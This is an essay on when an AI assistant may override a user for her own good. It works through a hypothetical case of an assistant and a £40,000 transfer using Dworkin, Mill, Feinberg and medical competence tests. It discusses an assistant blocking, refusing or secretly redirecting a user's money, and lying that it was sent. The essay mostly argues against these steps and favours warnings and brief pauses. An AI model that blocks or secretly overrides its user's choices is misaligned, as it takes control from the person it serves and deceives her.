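# When an AI may override a user who is mistaken about their own interests

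## What counts as paternalism when a machine does it

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Examples include a government making motorcyclists wear helmets, a doctor keeping a bad diagnosis from a patient, and a family member hiding sleeping pills from a depressed relative. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against it in *On Liberty* (1859). As Grill explains in the encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (2012), Mill denied society any right to intervene in matters that concern only a person and consenting others. Such a choice is self-regarding, meaning that its risks fall only on the chooser and on others who consent to them.

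An AI assistant able to send messages, place orders and move money can interfere in the same way. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems to support human flourishing, asks when such a system may constrain, redirect or resist what a user says they want for the user's longer-term good. Any answer needs an account of what counts as paternalism, and philosophers wrote the standard definitions with humans in mind.

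In a hypothetical case, Ana has £40,000 in savings and an assistant that can operate her bank account. One evening she tells it to put the whole sum into a single investment immediately. The assistant predicts that she will lose most of the money. The savings are hers and nobody else depends on them, so the choice is self-regarding.

### Dworkin's three conditions

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin wrote the definition from which much of the work on AI paternalism starts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, he proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting to do, Z when:

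1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or in some other way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. Clear cases of interference include threats of force, lies, withholding information that a person has a right to, and imposing requirements or conditions. A less clear case is a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, and it is hard to name a liberty that the father has taken away. Ana has a stronger claim than that child because the savings already belong to her, and an assistant that stops the transfer prevents her from using them.

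Grill finds two main accounts of interference in the literature. On one, interfering means restricting a person's choice by removing an option. On the other, it means substituting one's own judgement for hers and deciding for her. An assistant could do the first by blocking Ana's transfer and the second by buying government bonds with her money instead. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition, which also covers interference with a person's decision-making that goes against her values or ignores them. On that definition, an assistant could act paternalistically while Ana was still deciding, for instance by leaving certain investments off the list it showed her. The philosopher Michael Kühler (2021) describes a similar case in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, in which a meal-planning app leaves some foods out of its suggestions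 because the user's data point to an intolerance she doesn't know about.

The second condition, lack of consent, is broader than refusal. A person may neither consent nor object because she does not know what is going on, so a secret substitution meets the condition even if Ana never protests. Ana did set up the assistant herself and presumably accepted its terms, but Kühler replies that general consent to using a system is not consent to every particular influence it has. Someone may invite a friend to make suggestions about daily life and still have grounds for complaint on finding that the friend has been hiding good options. But Grill points out that people can give open-ended consent to someone else running a part of their lives, as when they hire a professional to manage their finances, and can normally revoke it at any time. Whether Ana consented therefore depends largely on what she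 signed up for. The assistant's refusal to buy a poor investment might fall within her consent if she had engaged it as a manager with discretion over her money, but an assistant she installed to carry out her instructions has no such authority.

Suppose that the bank supplies Ana's assistant, and that blocking the transfer protects her savings and keeps £40,000 on deposit with the bank. Read literally, the word "only" in the third condition would then mean that blocking the transfer is not paternalism. Dworkin wonders whether the word is too strong. Grill describes a way round this problem, which is to call reasons paternalistic rather than actions. A ban on drunk driving protects drunk drivers and everyone else on the road, so it is hard to say whether the ban as a whole is paternalistic, but one can still ask whether protecting the driver is a good reason for it. For Ana, the question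 becomes whether her own good is a good reason to stop her, whatever other reasons the bank may have. The bank's interest is still a reason for suspicion. The medical ethicist Bjørn Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, asks how anyone can know that a system restricts people in their own interest and not in that of its developers or providers.

### Whether software can be the paternalist

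Dworkin's third condition also refers to what X believes, which is the hardest part of the definition to apply to a machine. Kühler breaks the definition into four requirements: the paternalist must interact with the person intentionally, have some notion of what is good for them, interfere with their liberty or autonomy, and do so without their consent. He accepts that AI systems have no intentions and no conscious idea of the good, so he replaces intention with goal-oriented behaviour. The kind of health app he has in mind compares a user's tracked data, such as weight, heart rate and steps, with a target pattern. It computes which behaviour would benefit her, then influences her towards it using data on which motivation strategies tend to work. It behaves as if it had a notion of her good, although its programmers supplied the target. He concludes that the traditional definition applies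 with these amendments.

Goal-oriented behaviour may be too weak a test for paternalism, since even a seat-belt alarm has a goal in this sense, and few people would call the alarm itself a paternalist. Kühler's account excludes such devices because it also requires the system to be autonomous enough to choose its own means. Where engineers have fixed an app's responses in advance, the paternalism is theirs. For example, a daily transfer limit that a bank's engineers wrote into its software would be the bank's paternalism. But an assistant that reads Ana's messages, estimates her losses and decides how to stop her would itself be a paternalist.

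Kühler treats it as obvious that AI systems lack intentions, but some philosophers would now dispute this. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that the answer to his title question depends on whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, able to choose between alternatives. If an assistant passed that test, Dworkin's wording might need no amendment. Kühler's conclusion can also be reached without deciding whether AI systems have intentions. Grill notes that benevolence can lie in the justification for an act instead of in anyone's motive, so a law can be paternalistic because of its rationale, regardless of why a legislature first passed it. If a helmet law can be paternalistic without having beliefs, then software's lack of beliefs does not rule out paternalism either.

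Others accept that the interference is paternalistic but deny that the machine is responsible for it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* attributes the paternalism to the people who decide, on everyone else's behalf, which norms a robot will enforce. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that systems which recommend treatments rely on the values of those who program them. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they extended life, without considering its quality. An anonymous reviewer raised a similar objection to Kühler, that if a health insurer compels patients to use an app, the insurer is the paternalist. Kühler replies that when parents tell an older child to watch over a younger one, the parents may ultimately be paternalists, but the older child, who carries out the interferences, is one too. He adds that an app might come with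 a device by default, with no insurer involved.

The analogy shows that one interference can have more than one paternalist behind it, which is all Kühler's definition needs. The example of the default set-up is weaker, since some company chose the default. An older child can also answer for what she did, whereas Kühler concedes that health apps cannot debate reasons and so cannot justify the notion of health they apply. Conversational assistants have narrowed this gap, because Ana can at least ask hers why it stopped the transfer, but the company still sets the policy behind the answer. Hofmann argues that algorithmic paternalism deserves special attention because it has no apparent *pater*, no father whom anyone could question or hold to account. Ana could reasonably complain about what the assistant did and, separately, about the company that built it.

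### Soft and hard, weak and strong

Soft paternalism is the view that interference for a person's good is justified only when their choice is, or may be, uninformed or involuntary. In Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge, a soft paternalist would stop him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. Hard paternalism is the view that interference is sometimes justified even when the choice is informed and voluntary. Someone who thinks a helmet law should apply, for the rider's own good, even to a motorcyclist who has studied the accident figures is a hard paternalist.

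The line between soft and hard paternalism depends on how voluntary a choice is, meaning how free it is of ignorance, compulsion, and clouded or impaired judgement. Most behaviour falls in the middle of that scale. Grill observes that where the line falls matters a great deal, because soft paternalism is so widely accepted and hard paternalism so widely rejected. Some theorists keep the line fixed, while others raise it with the stakes and require a more voluntary choice from someone giving up her life than from someone giving blood. A bad outcome alone is poor evidence that a choice was involuntary. Someone who keeps classing a choice as involuntary only because its consequences look undesirable is imposing her own standard of reasonableness on the chooser, and Grill counts that as paternalism too, even if it is sometimes permissible.

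Kühler found it hard to imagine how a health app could check whether a user's decision was autonomous enough. Hofmann disagrees, arguing that a system can adapt its information to the person and test whether they have understood the main points before they decide. It seems right that a conversational assistant could check what a user understands, but it is less clear that the same test would reveal pressure or illness.

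Weak paternalism corrects only a person's means to their own ends, while strong paternalism also corrects the ends. In Kühler's example, he plans to take the bus to a concert, and a friend who thinks the bus will be too slow orders him a taxi. This is weak paternalism, because she doesn't interfere with his aim of hearing the concert. If she kept him away because she thought the concert a waste of his time, that would be strong paternalism. In Ana's case, the difference depends on what the money is for. If she means to buy a flat next spring, a very risky investment is probably a poor means to that end. If she wants the excitement of the bet, only a strong paternalist has grounds to object.

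Kühler thinks that the weak/strong distinction does not apply to health apps, because an app whose only built-in goal is health cannot tell whether its user values health for itself or as a means to something else. Hofmann replies that AI systems already predict preferences and identify people's intentions in many fields, so they can plausibly tell means from ends and interfere with either. His reply suits a general assistant better than a step counter. An assistant that had handled Ana's correspondence for a year would have some evidence of what she was saving for, though it could misread that evidence.

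The two distinctions are independent. Suppose someone prefers safety to convenience, knows what seat belts do, and still doesn't bother to wear one. Forcing her to buckle up is weak paternalism because it serves an end she already has. It is also hard paternalism if her choice was voluntary.

Some authors use the labels interchangeably. *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, for example, treats "soft" and "weak" as synonyms, and does the same with "hard" and "strong". Economists' usage causes more confusion. Grill warns that economists often call paternalism soft when the interference is mild, which in practice usually means that it leaves people's options open. The philosophers' distinction depends on whether the person's choice is voluntary. Seizing a stranger by the arm at the edge of the broken bridge is forceful, but it is soft in the philosophers' sense if he may not know of the danger. An economist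 might also call it soft when an investment app arranges its menu to steer a calm, well-informed customer, even though that customer's choice was already voluntary.

### From informing to acting in secret

All these definitions treat interference as one thing, but an assistant that predicts a mistake can respond in many ways. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to vulnerable users, criticizes existing alignment methods (techniques for making AI systems behave as intended) for reducing the matter to safety versus autonomy and leaving the strategies in between largely unspecified. *When Should an AI Act?* (2026) recommends that AI agents vary how strongly and in what way they intervene, rather than only choosing whether to intervene. The possible responses to Ana's transfer can be ordered roughly from mildest to most intrusive.

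| Step | What the assistant does about the £40,000 |
|---|---|
| Inform | Shows Ana the firm's record and what share of her savings she is committing |
| Warn | Tells her that it expects a loss and advises against the investment |
| Ask for confirmation | Makes her press a second button before it sends the money |
| Delay | Holds the transfer until morning, then sends it unless she cancels |
| Change the default | Fills in £4,000 as the amount and lets her raise it to £40,000 |
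| Decline to help | Refuses to make the transfer but leaves her free to make it herself |
| Block | Prevents the transfer, including through the bank's own app |
| Act otherwise in secret | Tells her the money has gone to the firm and puts it in a savings account |

Honest information and warnings probably do not meet Dworkin's first condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point about warning labels on cigarette packets, which do not interfere with smokers' liberty or autonomy. An assistant that exaggerated the danger to frighten Ana off would be deceiving her, and would belong near the bottom of the table despite its friendly wording.

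Designers have built confirmations and delays into software, often to make people stop and think. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several. One interface requires a second button press before it shows an AI model's prediction, and another withholds the model's suggestion for 30 seconds so that users can form their own view first. Other designs make people sit through a short breathing animation, or rotate their phone three times, before an app opens. These frictions are a minor inconvenience. So is a delay until morning for Ana, unless the offer closes at midnight, in which case the delay has the same effect as a block. Grill sees no clear distinction between burdening an option and preventing it outright, so the order of the steps can only be approximate.

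Behavioural economists call a changed default a nudge. It is an open question whether declining to help needs the same justification as blocking. An assistant overrides Ana when it blocks, replaces or secretly alters what she chose, as it does in the last two rows. *When Should an AI Act?* largely rules out both cases, since it holds that users should be able to defer, reject or modify the actions an agent suggests.

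Secret action comes last because Ana cannot contest what she does not know about. If the assistant blocks her openly, she can complain or go to a branch in the morning. Dworkin describes a husband who swaps his sleeping pills for cough medicine so that his wife cannot harm herself with them, and notes that many paternalistic lies make an option harder to take while hiding this from the person. The assistant could deceive Ana even if it left the final click to her. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give a user control over the action that output carries out. If the assistant filled in the payment form with a different fund's details and Ana approved it without noticing, she would have authorised a purchase she never chose.

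### Four versions of the savings case

Ana's instruction, the sum and the assistant's prediction are the same in every version, and the assistant can take any of the eight steps. The versions differ in what Ana knows, the state she is in, and what she has asked for in the past.

- In the first, Ana does not know that a regulator has just issued a warning about the firm.
- In the second, her messages suggest a manic episode, a spell of abnormally high mood and energy that can impair judgement.
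- In the third, she asked the assistant a month ago to block any such transfer.
- In the fourth, she is informed, she is competent, meaning able to make this particular decision at this time, and she wants the gamble.

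## Mill's bridge and the user who does not know the facts

In the first version of the savings case, Ana does not know that a regulator has just issued a warning about the firm she wants to pay. This kind of ignorance is the least disputed reason for interfering with someone for her own good. Most discussions of it start with Mill's example of the damaged bridge.

### What Mill wrote

Mill's example is in chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, where he considers how far the authorities may go to prevent accidents. A man is about to cross a bridge that others have found to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill holds that a public officer, or anyone else, may seize the man and turn him back. This does not really infringe his liberty, Mill argues, because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the river.

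The officer may seize the man because the bridge is known to be unsafe, nobody can warn him in time, and he does not want to fall. If the danger were only a rumour, the officer might be turning back a man who would have crossed safely. If there were time to shout, a warning would be enough. And if the man wanted to fall, stopping him would frustrate his desire instead of serving it.

Mill narrows the permission in his next sentence. When harm is possible but not certain, he thinks only the person himself can judge whether his motive justifies the risk, so others should warn him and leave him free to cross. A man whose sick daughter is on the other side might hurry over a bridge that will probably hold, and the officer cannot know how much reaching her matters to him. Mill makes an exception for children and for people too delirious, excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

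The difference between certainty and danger matters in Ana's case because the assistant knows that the regulator has issued a warning but only predicts that she will lose most of her money. In Mill's terms, the predicted loss is a danger. So if the assistant can reach Ana, Mill gives it a reason to tell her about the warning but no reason to stop her.

A few lines later Mill applies the same reasoning to the sale of poisons. The law may require a label on the bottle, since no buyer could want to be unaware that the contents are poisonous. But requiring every buyer to bring a doctor's certificate would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. Showing Ana the regulator's notice is like labelling the bottle. Refusing to send the money until a financial adviser approves the transfer would be closer to requiring the certificate.

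### Feinberg's sliding standard

Mill's officer knows the bridge is unsafe, but he has to guess what the man knows and wants. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built his account of soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986) around that guess.

Feinberg was writing about the criminal law, and *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* stresses that this restriction matters, since Feinberg thinks criminal penalties coerce people differently from a tax. His account of the bridge nevertheless covers private people. He explains that, under soft paternalism, legislators should not punish a passer-by who grabs someone in a drug-induced frenzy before he can cut his own throat. There is no obvious reason the same principle should not apply to a bank or the maker of an assistant.

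Feinberg first describes a perfectly voluntary choice. The chooser is competent, and nobody has coerced or manipulated her. She knows the facts and the likely consequences, and nothing is temporarily distorting her judgement, such as fatigue, rage, a headache or severe time pressure. He thinks that people hardly ever choose like this, and that it would be absurd to demand it. A choice only has to be voluntary enough, and how much is enough depends on what could go wrong.

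The more serious and probable the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a friend may tell him but should not stop him. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, the friend must step in and find out whether he knows what he is doing. Feinberg would also require a choice to be less voluntary when the chance of serious injury is 20% than when it is 50%. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, which uses "weak" for what Feinberg calls "soft", gives a similar reading of Mill, in which interference requires both a defect in the decision and a harm to the person who makes it.

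Feinberg also sets a higher standard of voluntariness for irreversible harms, because a mistake about whether the person chose them can't be corrected. His example is a man who plans to start taking heroin. The man may know that heroin is addictive but have little idea what addiction is like, so Feinberg suggests that he talk to advanced addicts first. If he still wants the drug once he fully appreciates the dangers, Feinberg counts his choice as voluntary, even by the higher standard. Losing £40,000 is less final than addiction or death, but Ana may never recover the money if the firm is fraudulent, and that justifies more care than a purchase she could return would.

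Someone else's opinion that Ana's goal is not worth the risk does not raise the standard. If it did, Feinberg says, the soft paternalist would be bringing in his own judgement of what is worthwhile. But if she doesn't know of a safer way to reach the same goal, her choice is less voluntary than it looks. Suppose she wants to invest in wind farms and picks a riskier firm, unaware that a well-regulated fund holds the same farms. If she hears about the fund and still prefers the firm, Feinberg would let her go ahead, even if she cannot explain why.

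On this theory, the officer at the bridge presumes that the man does not know the danger, because people step onto unsafe bridges by mistake far more often than on purpose. The officer may therefore hold the man until he finds out whether this is so. Feinberg insists that evidence can always overturn the presumption, and that the man should not have to prove that he is calm, competent and free. He also thinks that few kinds of behaviour support such a presumption, and that suicide generally does not, because people kill themselves for such varied reasons. Investors knowingly make large, risky bets every day, so the assistant can infer little about what Ana knows from the size of her transfer. Far fewer people would knowingly pay a firm that a regulator has just warned about, so the assistant has a good reason to check with her.

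Unlike Mill, Feinberg allows a brief interference even when the harm is only probable, but he is just as strict as Mill about ending it. Soft paternalism is meant to protect people from harms they have not truly chosen to suffer or risk. Someone who knows the danger and persists has chosen the risk, so restraining her any longer requires a hard paternalist's justification. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dworkin imagines a walker who speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist must still let him go if he turns out to know the bridge is unsafe and to want to die.

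### A machine at the bridge

Mill's officer has only a few seconds to shout a warning. An assistant can write to Ana as soon as she gives the instruction, quote the regulator's notice, link to it and ask whether she has seen it. It could also have warned Dworkin's walker in Japanese. The right to seize someone exists only when a warning would fail, so a system that can nearly always warn people will seldom have that right. Warnings take time and effort to read, and someone who gets one with every purchase will soon stop reading them. The assistant should therefore warn people less often, about facts that are likely to change their minds, rather than start blocking them.

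Software can leave less time for a warning than a person would. A trading program, for example, could place hundreds of orders before its user had read a sentence about the first. But an assistant that controls when Ana's money leaves the account can wait for her answer, so it usually causes any shortage of time itself. Suppose, though, that Ana has already scheduled a payment to the firm for 3 a.m., and the regulator issues its warning at 2 a.m., while she is asleep. Mill's reasoning would support holding the payment until she wakes up and can read the notice, but not cancelling it for good.

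Some fighter aircraft carry a system that takes control from the pilot under very nearly the conditions Mill set. The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which compares an aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, the system waits until almost the last moment when the aircraft can still recover. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot, who can also override it. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second and avoiding collisions third. They would rather the system fail to prevent some crashes than take control from pilots who were flying low on purpose.

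The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his jet went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The system pulled the jet out of the dive.

Auto GCAS uses the laws of motion to predict an aircraft's path only a few seconds ahead, so its prediction is close to certain. It acts when a warning would come too late, and its designers can safely assume that pilots do not want to hit the ground. An assistant's forecast about an investment is much less reliable. Ana is awake and can be warned, and some people do want to gamble. Auto GCAS also returns control to the pilot within seconds, whereas an assistant that secretly moved Ana's money into bonds would leave her to discover and reverse the purchase.

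Mill's officer can also point to the crack in the bridge, whereas an assistant may base its forecast on patterns in the records of thousands of firms, which Ana cannot check. If it says only that she will probably lose her money, she does not learn why. She could reasonably discount such a forecast, so going ahead would not show that she had misunderstood anything. Nor has anyone established the danger the way an engineer's inspection establishes that a bridge is unsafe. The regulator's notice is much better evidence, because she can open it on the regulator's website and judge it for herself.

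### Pausing to tell Ana

A rough calculation shows that a pause is easy to justify. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that Ana doesn't know about the notice. She could lose the whole £40,000, and holding the transfer long enough to tell her will cost her £50, perhaps through a slightly worse price. If the pause saved the full sum whenever she didn't know, it would save her 0.3 × £40,000, or £12,000, on average.

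That figure is too high, because some people would read the notice and invest anyway, and the firm might not lose everything. Suppose only half of the unaware people would cancel, and each would otherwise have lost £20,000. The average saving is then 0.3 × 0.5 × £20,000, or £3,000, sixty times the cost. On these assumptions, the pause would break even at a 0.5% chance that Ana was unaware.

Ana pays the £50 even if she has already read the notice, so informed customers bear a small cost for the sake of uninformed ones. Few would complain when £40,000 is at stake. They would be right to complain if the assistant imposed the same £50 pause on a £100 purchase, where a 30% chance of ignorance makes the pause worth at most £30. This fits Feinberg's rule that higher stakes call for more checking.

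Now suppose Ana reads the notice, says she understands it, and tells the assistant to go ahead. There may still be a small chance, say 2%, that she has misread it. Showing the notice again would correct few misreadings. If it corrected one in twenty, a second pause would save an average of 0.02 × 0.05 × £20,000, or £20, which is less than the pause costs. The assistant may still predict a loss, and might calculate that blocking the transfer would save her thousands of pounds. But if it blocked the transfer, it would be replacing her view of whether the gamble is worthwhile with its own, and her ignorance no longer gives it a reason to do that.

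A ticked box would be weak evidence that Ana had understood. With £40,000 at stake, the assistant could reasonably ask her what the regulator says about the firm. Feinberg proposes a more demanding test for motorcyclists who want to ride without a helmet. They would take a course with graphic films of collisions, statistics on the risks, and a written examination. He would then treat those who still refused to wear a helmet as choosing voluntarily, including people who were merely careless. Like his examination, the question to Ana would test what she knows, and she would not have to persuade the assistant that her reasons were good.

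### Whether every bad choice is an ignorant one

A soft paternalist might be able to justify interfering with almost anyone, because people who make bad choices have usually failed to foresee something. Feinberg notes that if a false belief about the consequences made a choice nonvoluntary, every losing bet would be nonvoluntary from the start, and nobody could be said to gamble voluntarily until she had won. An assistant that used this standard could block any investment of Ana's that it expected to fail, on the grounds that she didn't know it would fail.

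Part of the answer is Aristotle's distinction, which Feinberg adopts, between acting in ignorance and acting because of it. If Ana would have made the transfer with the notice in front of her, her ignorance made no difference. This test has to leave out the final result, because she would not invest if she knew she would lose. Ana knows she can't foresee the price, and that uncertainty is part of what she is choosing, but she can't take account of a notice she has never heard of. So it seems right to count facts that someone could tell her now and to exclude an outcome that nobody yet knows.

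The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that Feinberg's view still goes too far. On his reading, it implies that anyone who misjudges the best way to reach a goal, or is temporarily wrong about what matters most to him, acts nonvoluntarily to that extent. Feinberg replies that confusion about values is different from a mistake of fact. A person who is muddled about her own values is responsible for the muddle and has a right to act on it. Someone who shakes arsenic on his eggs because the labels have been switched is making a factual mistake, so he does not poison himself voluntarily, even though he seasons his food voluntarily. Dworkin draws a similar line between two people who want to jump out of a window. He would restrain the one who expects to float to the ground, but he would not use the same justification to restrain the one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

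Arneson would also ask whether the person had a fair chance to avoid the factual mistake. On his view, the officer may stop a man at an unmarked bridge, but not at one with a clear warning sign, because anyone who ignores the sign is responsible for his mistake. Feinberg finds this too harsh. He imagines a walker who reads the sign, hears the officer's warning and dismisses it as a lie. Feinberg would stop him because the man, though stubborn, has not chosen to fall onto the rocks.

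Jason Hanna, a philosopher who defends paternalism in *In Our Best Interest* (2018), argues that people who are to blame for their own ignorance pose a dilemma for soft paternalists who reject hard paternalism. If blameworthy ignorance justifies interference, soft paternalists must allow far more interference than they want, perhaps including restrictions on a smoker who has never bothered to look up the risks. If it doesn't, they must let a careless man walk onto a bridge that is about to collapse. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls Hanna's arguments against the hard/soft distinction excellent and counts them among the book's main achievements.

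The best reply is that ignorance can justify telling someone a fact without justifying anything more. Suppose Ana received an email about the regulator's warning and deleted it unread. Her ignorance is her own fault, but the assistant doesn't wrong her by pausing to show her the notice. A soft paternalist can accept many interferences this slight. The smoker, too, would get the facts and keep his cigarettes. But this reply works only where information can cure the ignorance, so it doesn't help with Feinberg's stubborn walker, who has heard the facts and does not believe them.

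Cases like his give some support to the legal scholar Thaddeus Mason Pope, who argues in *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* (2005) that Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to justify restrictions that are in fact hard paternalism. Pope had made the same charge in his dissertation, *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002), where he also argues that hard paternalism is sometimes permissible. He could therefore accept some of these restrictions, but he wants people to state the real reason for them so that others can criticise it. In *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (2004), he adds that a writer who mistakes a hard policy for a soft one will apply the wrong tests to it and may endorse it too readily.

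Feinberg's treatment of the stubborn walker looks like a stretch. The officer has told him about the danger, and the usual rule is that the officer must then stop interfering. Feinberg avoids that result by treating a fact the man refuses to believe as one he does not know. Someone could use the same reasoning to say that Ana is not properly informed until she agrees with her assistant.

Feinberg has two defences. First, he applies the exception only where the danger is close to certain and the person is defying clear evidence. He would stop a man from jumping off a tall building with iron wings, but he would let a scientist jump with plastic wings after ten years of research and testing, even if most of his colleagues doubted the wings would work. Second, Feinberg declines to use the soft label in some cases where it would be convenient. He says people who ride without helmets are typically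 not acting on a gross factual mistake, so soft paternalism offers little support for compulsory helmets. He rejects an outright ban on smoking as the purest hard paternalism.

Suppose Ana reads the notice and replies that the regulator is only protecting the big banks. If the notice reports a suspicion that the firm misleads investors, she is disputing an expert opinion, and the assistant should send the money. But suppose the police had confirmed that the firm did not exist and that the account belonged to a fraudster. Her belief that she was buying an investment would then resemble the belief that iron wings can fly, and Feinberg's exception would allow the bank to keep holding the money. The bank would also have a non-paternalistic reason to hold it, because doing so would prevent a theft. Pope's demand for openness would still apply, so the bank should tell Ana that it is overruling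 her and show her the evidence.

Another objection, which Szerletics makes in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, is that nobody can set an objective threshold for how much voluntariness is enough. Feinberg's sliding standard makes the problem more visible, because the threshold moves from case to case. Feinberg would answer that courts already have to rule that a will, a confession or a contract is either voluntary or not, and that they draw the line in different places for different purposes. An AI company would have to do the same when it decided how sure its assistant must be that a customer knows the facts. If falling short of that threshold only triggers a pause, setting it badly costs Ana £50, but if it triggers a block, she loses her say over £40,000.

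## Competence and the user who is unable to decide

In the second version of the savings case, the doubt is about Ana's state of mind. She has sent the assistant sixty messages since yesterday morning, mentions that she hasn't slept, and writes that she finally sees how markets work. Then she tells it to move the £40,000. If these are signs of mania, telling her another fact about the firm may not help, because she may be unable to use it.

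Competence, also called decision-making capacity in law and medicine, is only one part of voluntariness, since a competent person can still be misinformed or under pressure. Many practical tests for competence come from medicine, where a patient's consent to treatment is valid only if she is competent to give it.

### Four abilities

In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso say that a competent patient can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate her situation and its consequences, and reason about her options.

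*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer. A surgeon recommends amputating her leg below the knee, but she refuses, saying that she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor, who has known her for 15 years, has noticed her becoming more confused over the past year and thinks she may now be depressed.

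She could fail the test in several ways. If her illness made her agree to the operation at breakfast, refuse it at noon and agree again by evening, she would not be communicating a stable choice. If she still thought, after several explanations, that the surgeon meant to bandage the foot, she would not understand the proposal. She might understand that gangrene kills people but fail to appreciate her own situation, insisting that her blackened foot is only dirty. Appelbaum names delusions and pathological denial as the most common causes of this failure. Her reasoning would be in doubt if she said that she wanted above all to live until her granddaughter's wedding, agreed that only the operation would let her, and refused it without being able to relate her refusal to that goal.

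The test of reasoning concerns how she reaches her decision. Appelbaum states that patients have a right to make unreasonable choices, so if the woman has all four abilities, her refusal stands even though it will probably kill her.

An assistant could put similar questions to Ana.

| Ability | What the assistant could ask | An answer that would raise doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate a choice | "Do you want me to send the money?" | She says yes, no and yes again within ten minutes, without giving any reason |
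| Understand | "What does the regulator say about this firm?" | She has the notice in front of her and cannot say what it is about |
| Appreciate | "What would happen to you if the firm failed?" | Other investors could lose their money, but she can't, because the market obeys her |
| Reason | "How did you choose this over the other options?" | She wants the money safe for a flat, agrees that this isn't safe, and cannot relate the two |

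Edmund Howe, a physician, reports that some psychiatrists would also require a patient's choice to fit what she has valued in the past, or to have a reasonable basis that other people can see. If Ana has been a cautious saver for ten years, comparing her choice with her past might well help to detect mania, but the same comparison would count against anyone who had simply changed her mind. Requiring a basis that others find reasonable goes further, because the assessor's own view of a good choice can then affect the result.

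A diagnosis does not replace the four questions. Appelbaum reports that about half of patients hospitalized with an acute episode of schizophrenia are impaired in at least one element of competence, compared with 20–25% of those admitted with depression. Patients with symptomatic bipolar disorder, the illness in which mania typically occurs, may have impairments similar to those of the schizophrenia group. So even if the assistant knew that Ana was manic, she might still be able to make this decision.

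### The Mental Capacity Act

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects people from assessors who infer incapacity too readily. Others must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it. They may treat her as unable to decide only after all practicable steps to help her have failed, and not merely because her decision is unwise.

The Act's test overlaps with the four abilities. A person lacks capacity if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision, but only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. A healthy person who reasons badly about shares therefore has capacity, however much money she is about to lose. The disturbance may be temporary, so a manic episode could qualify.

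A condition, or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions, does not by itself establish incapacity. Sixty excited messages, for example, would not be enough. In legal proceedings, incapacity must be proved on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not.

Mill worried about this kind of inference. Szerletics recounts his fear that anyone who did "what nobody does" could face a lunacy commission and lose control of their property. Mill complained that these inquiries pried into the small details of daily life and presented anything unusual to the jury as evidence of insanity. An assistant that has handled Ana's correspondence for a year has far more of those details than a Victorian jury did. Mill also wrote that in madhouses, sober statements of fact and protests against injustice were taken as further delusion. An assistant would repeat this mistake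 if it treated Ana's anger at a blocked payment as another symptom.

The duty to help first suits an assistant better. An assistant can explain the investment in simpler language, compare it with a savings account, and go over the same point as many times as the user needs. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, examine how language models could support informed consent in this way. They draw on a view that autonomy depends on knowledge and social support, not on deciding alone. On that view, a person who would fail a competence test by herself might pass it with good help. If Ana's thoughts are racing, more explanation may do little for her, but other kinds of help might work. Appelbaum suggests bringing in a trusted confidant when fear or anxiety stops a patient from taking in information, and a sister on the telephone might similarly get Ana to slow down.

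### Whether the bar should rise with the risk

The woman with gangrene will probably die if her doctors accept her refusal, so Appelbaum would require her to perform relatively well on the four abilities. A patient refusing a flu jab could perform less well and still be judged competent. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend this risk-relative standard in *Deciding for Others* (1989). A US presidential commission on medical ethics also endorsed it, and Appelbaum adds that many experts believe courts already decide cases this way. The standard resembles Feinberg's sliding standard of voluntariness, which also requires more of a chooser as the possible harm grows.

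The case for making a competence test harder as the stakes rise starts from the two mistakes an assessor can make. She can let an incompetent person come to harm, or she can take a decision away from a competent one. When the decision is minor, the first mistake does little damage, so the test can be easy. When a life is at stake, that mistake may be fatal, and a harder test will prevent more of those deaths.

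Critics object that the standard lets an assessor call a patient incompetent for disagreeing. Suppose the woman's understanding is middling. Her doctors think amputation is the safer course, so if she accepts it, she faces the easier test and passes. If she refuses, she faces the harder test and fails, even though her understanding is the same. This matters in practice because doctors have traditionally begun a formal assessment when a patient refuses what they recommend.

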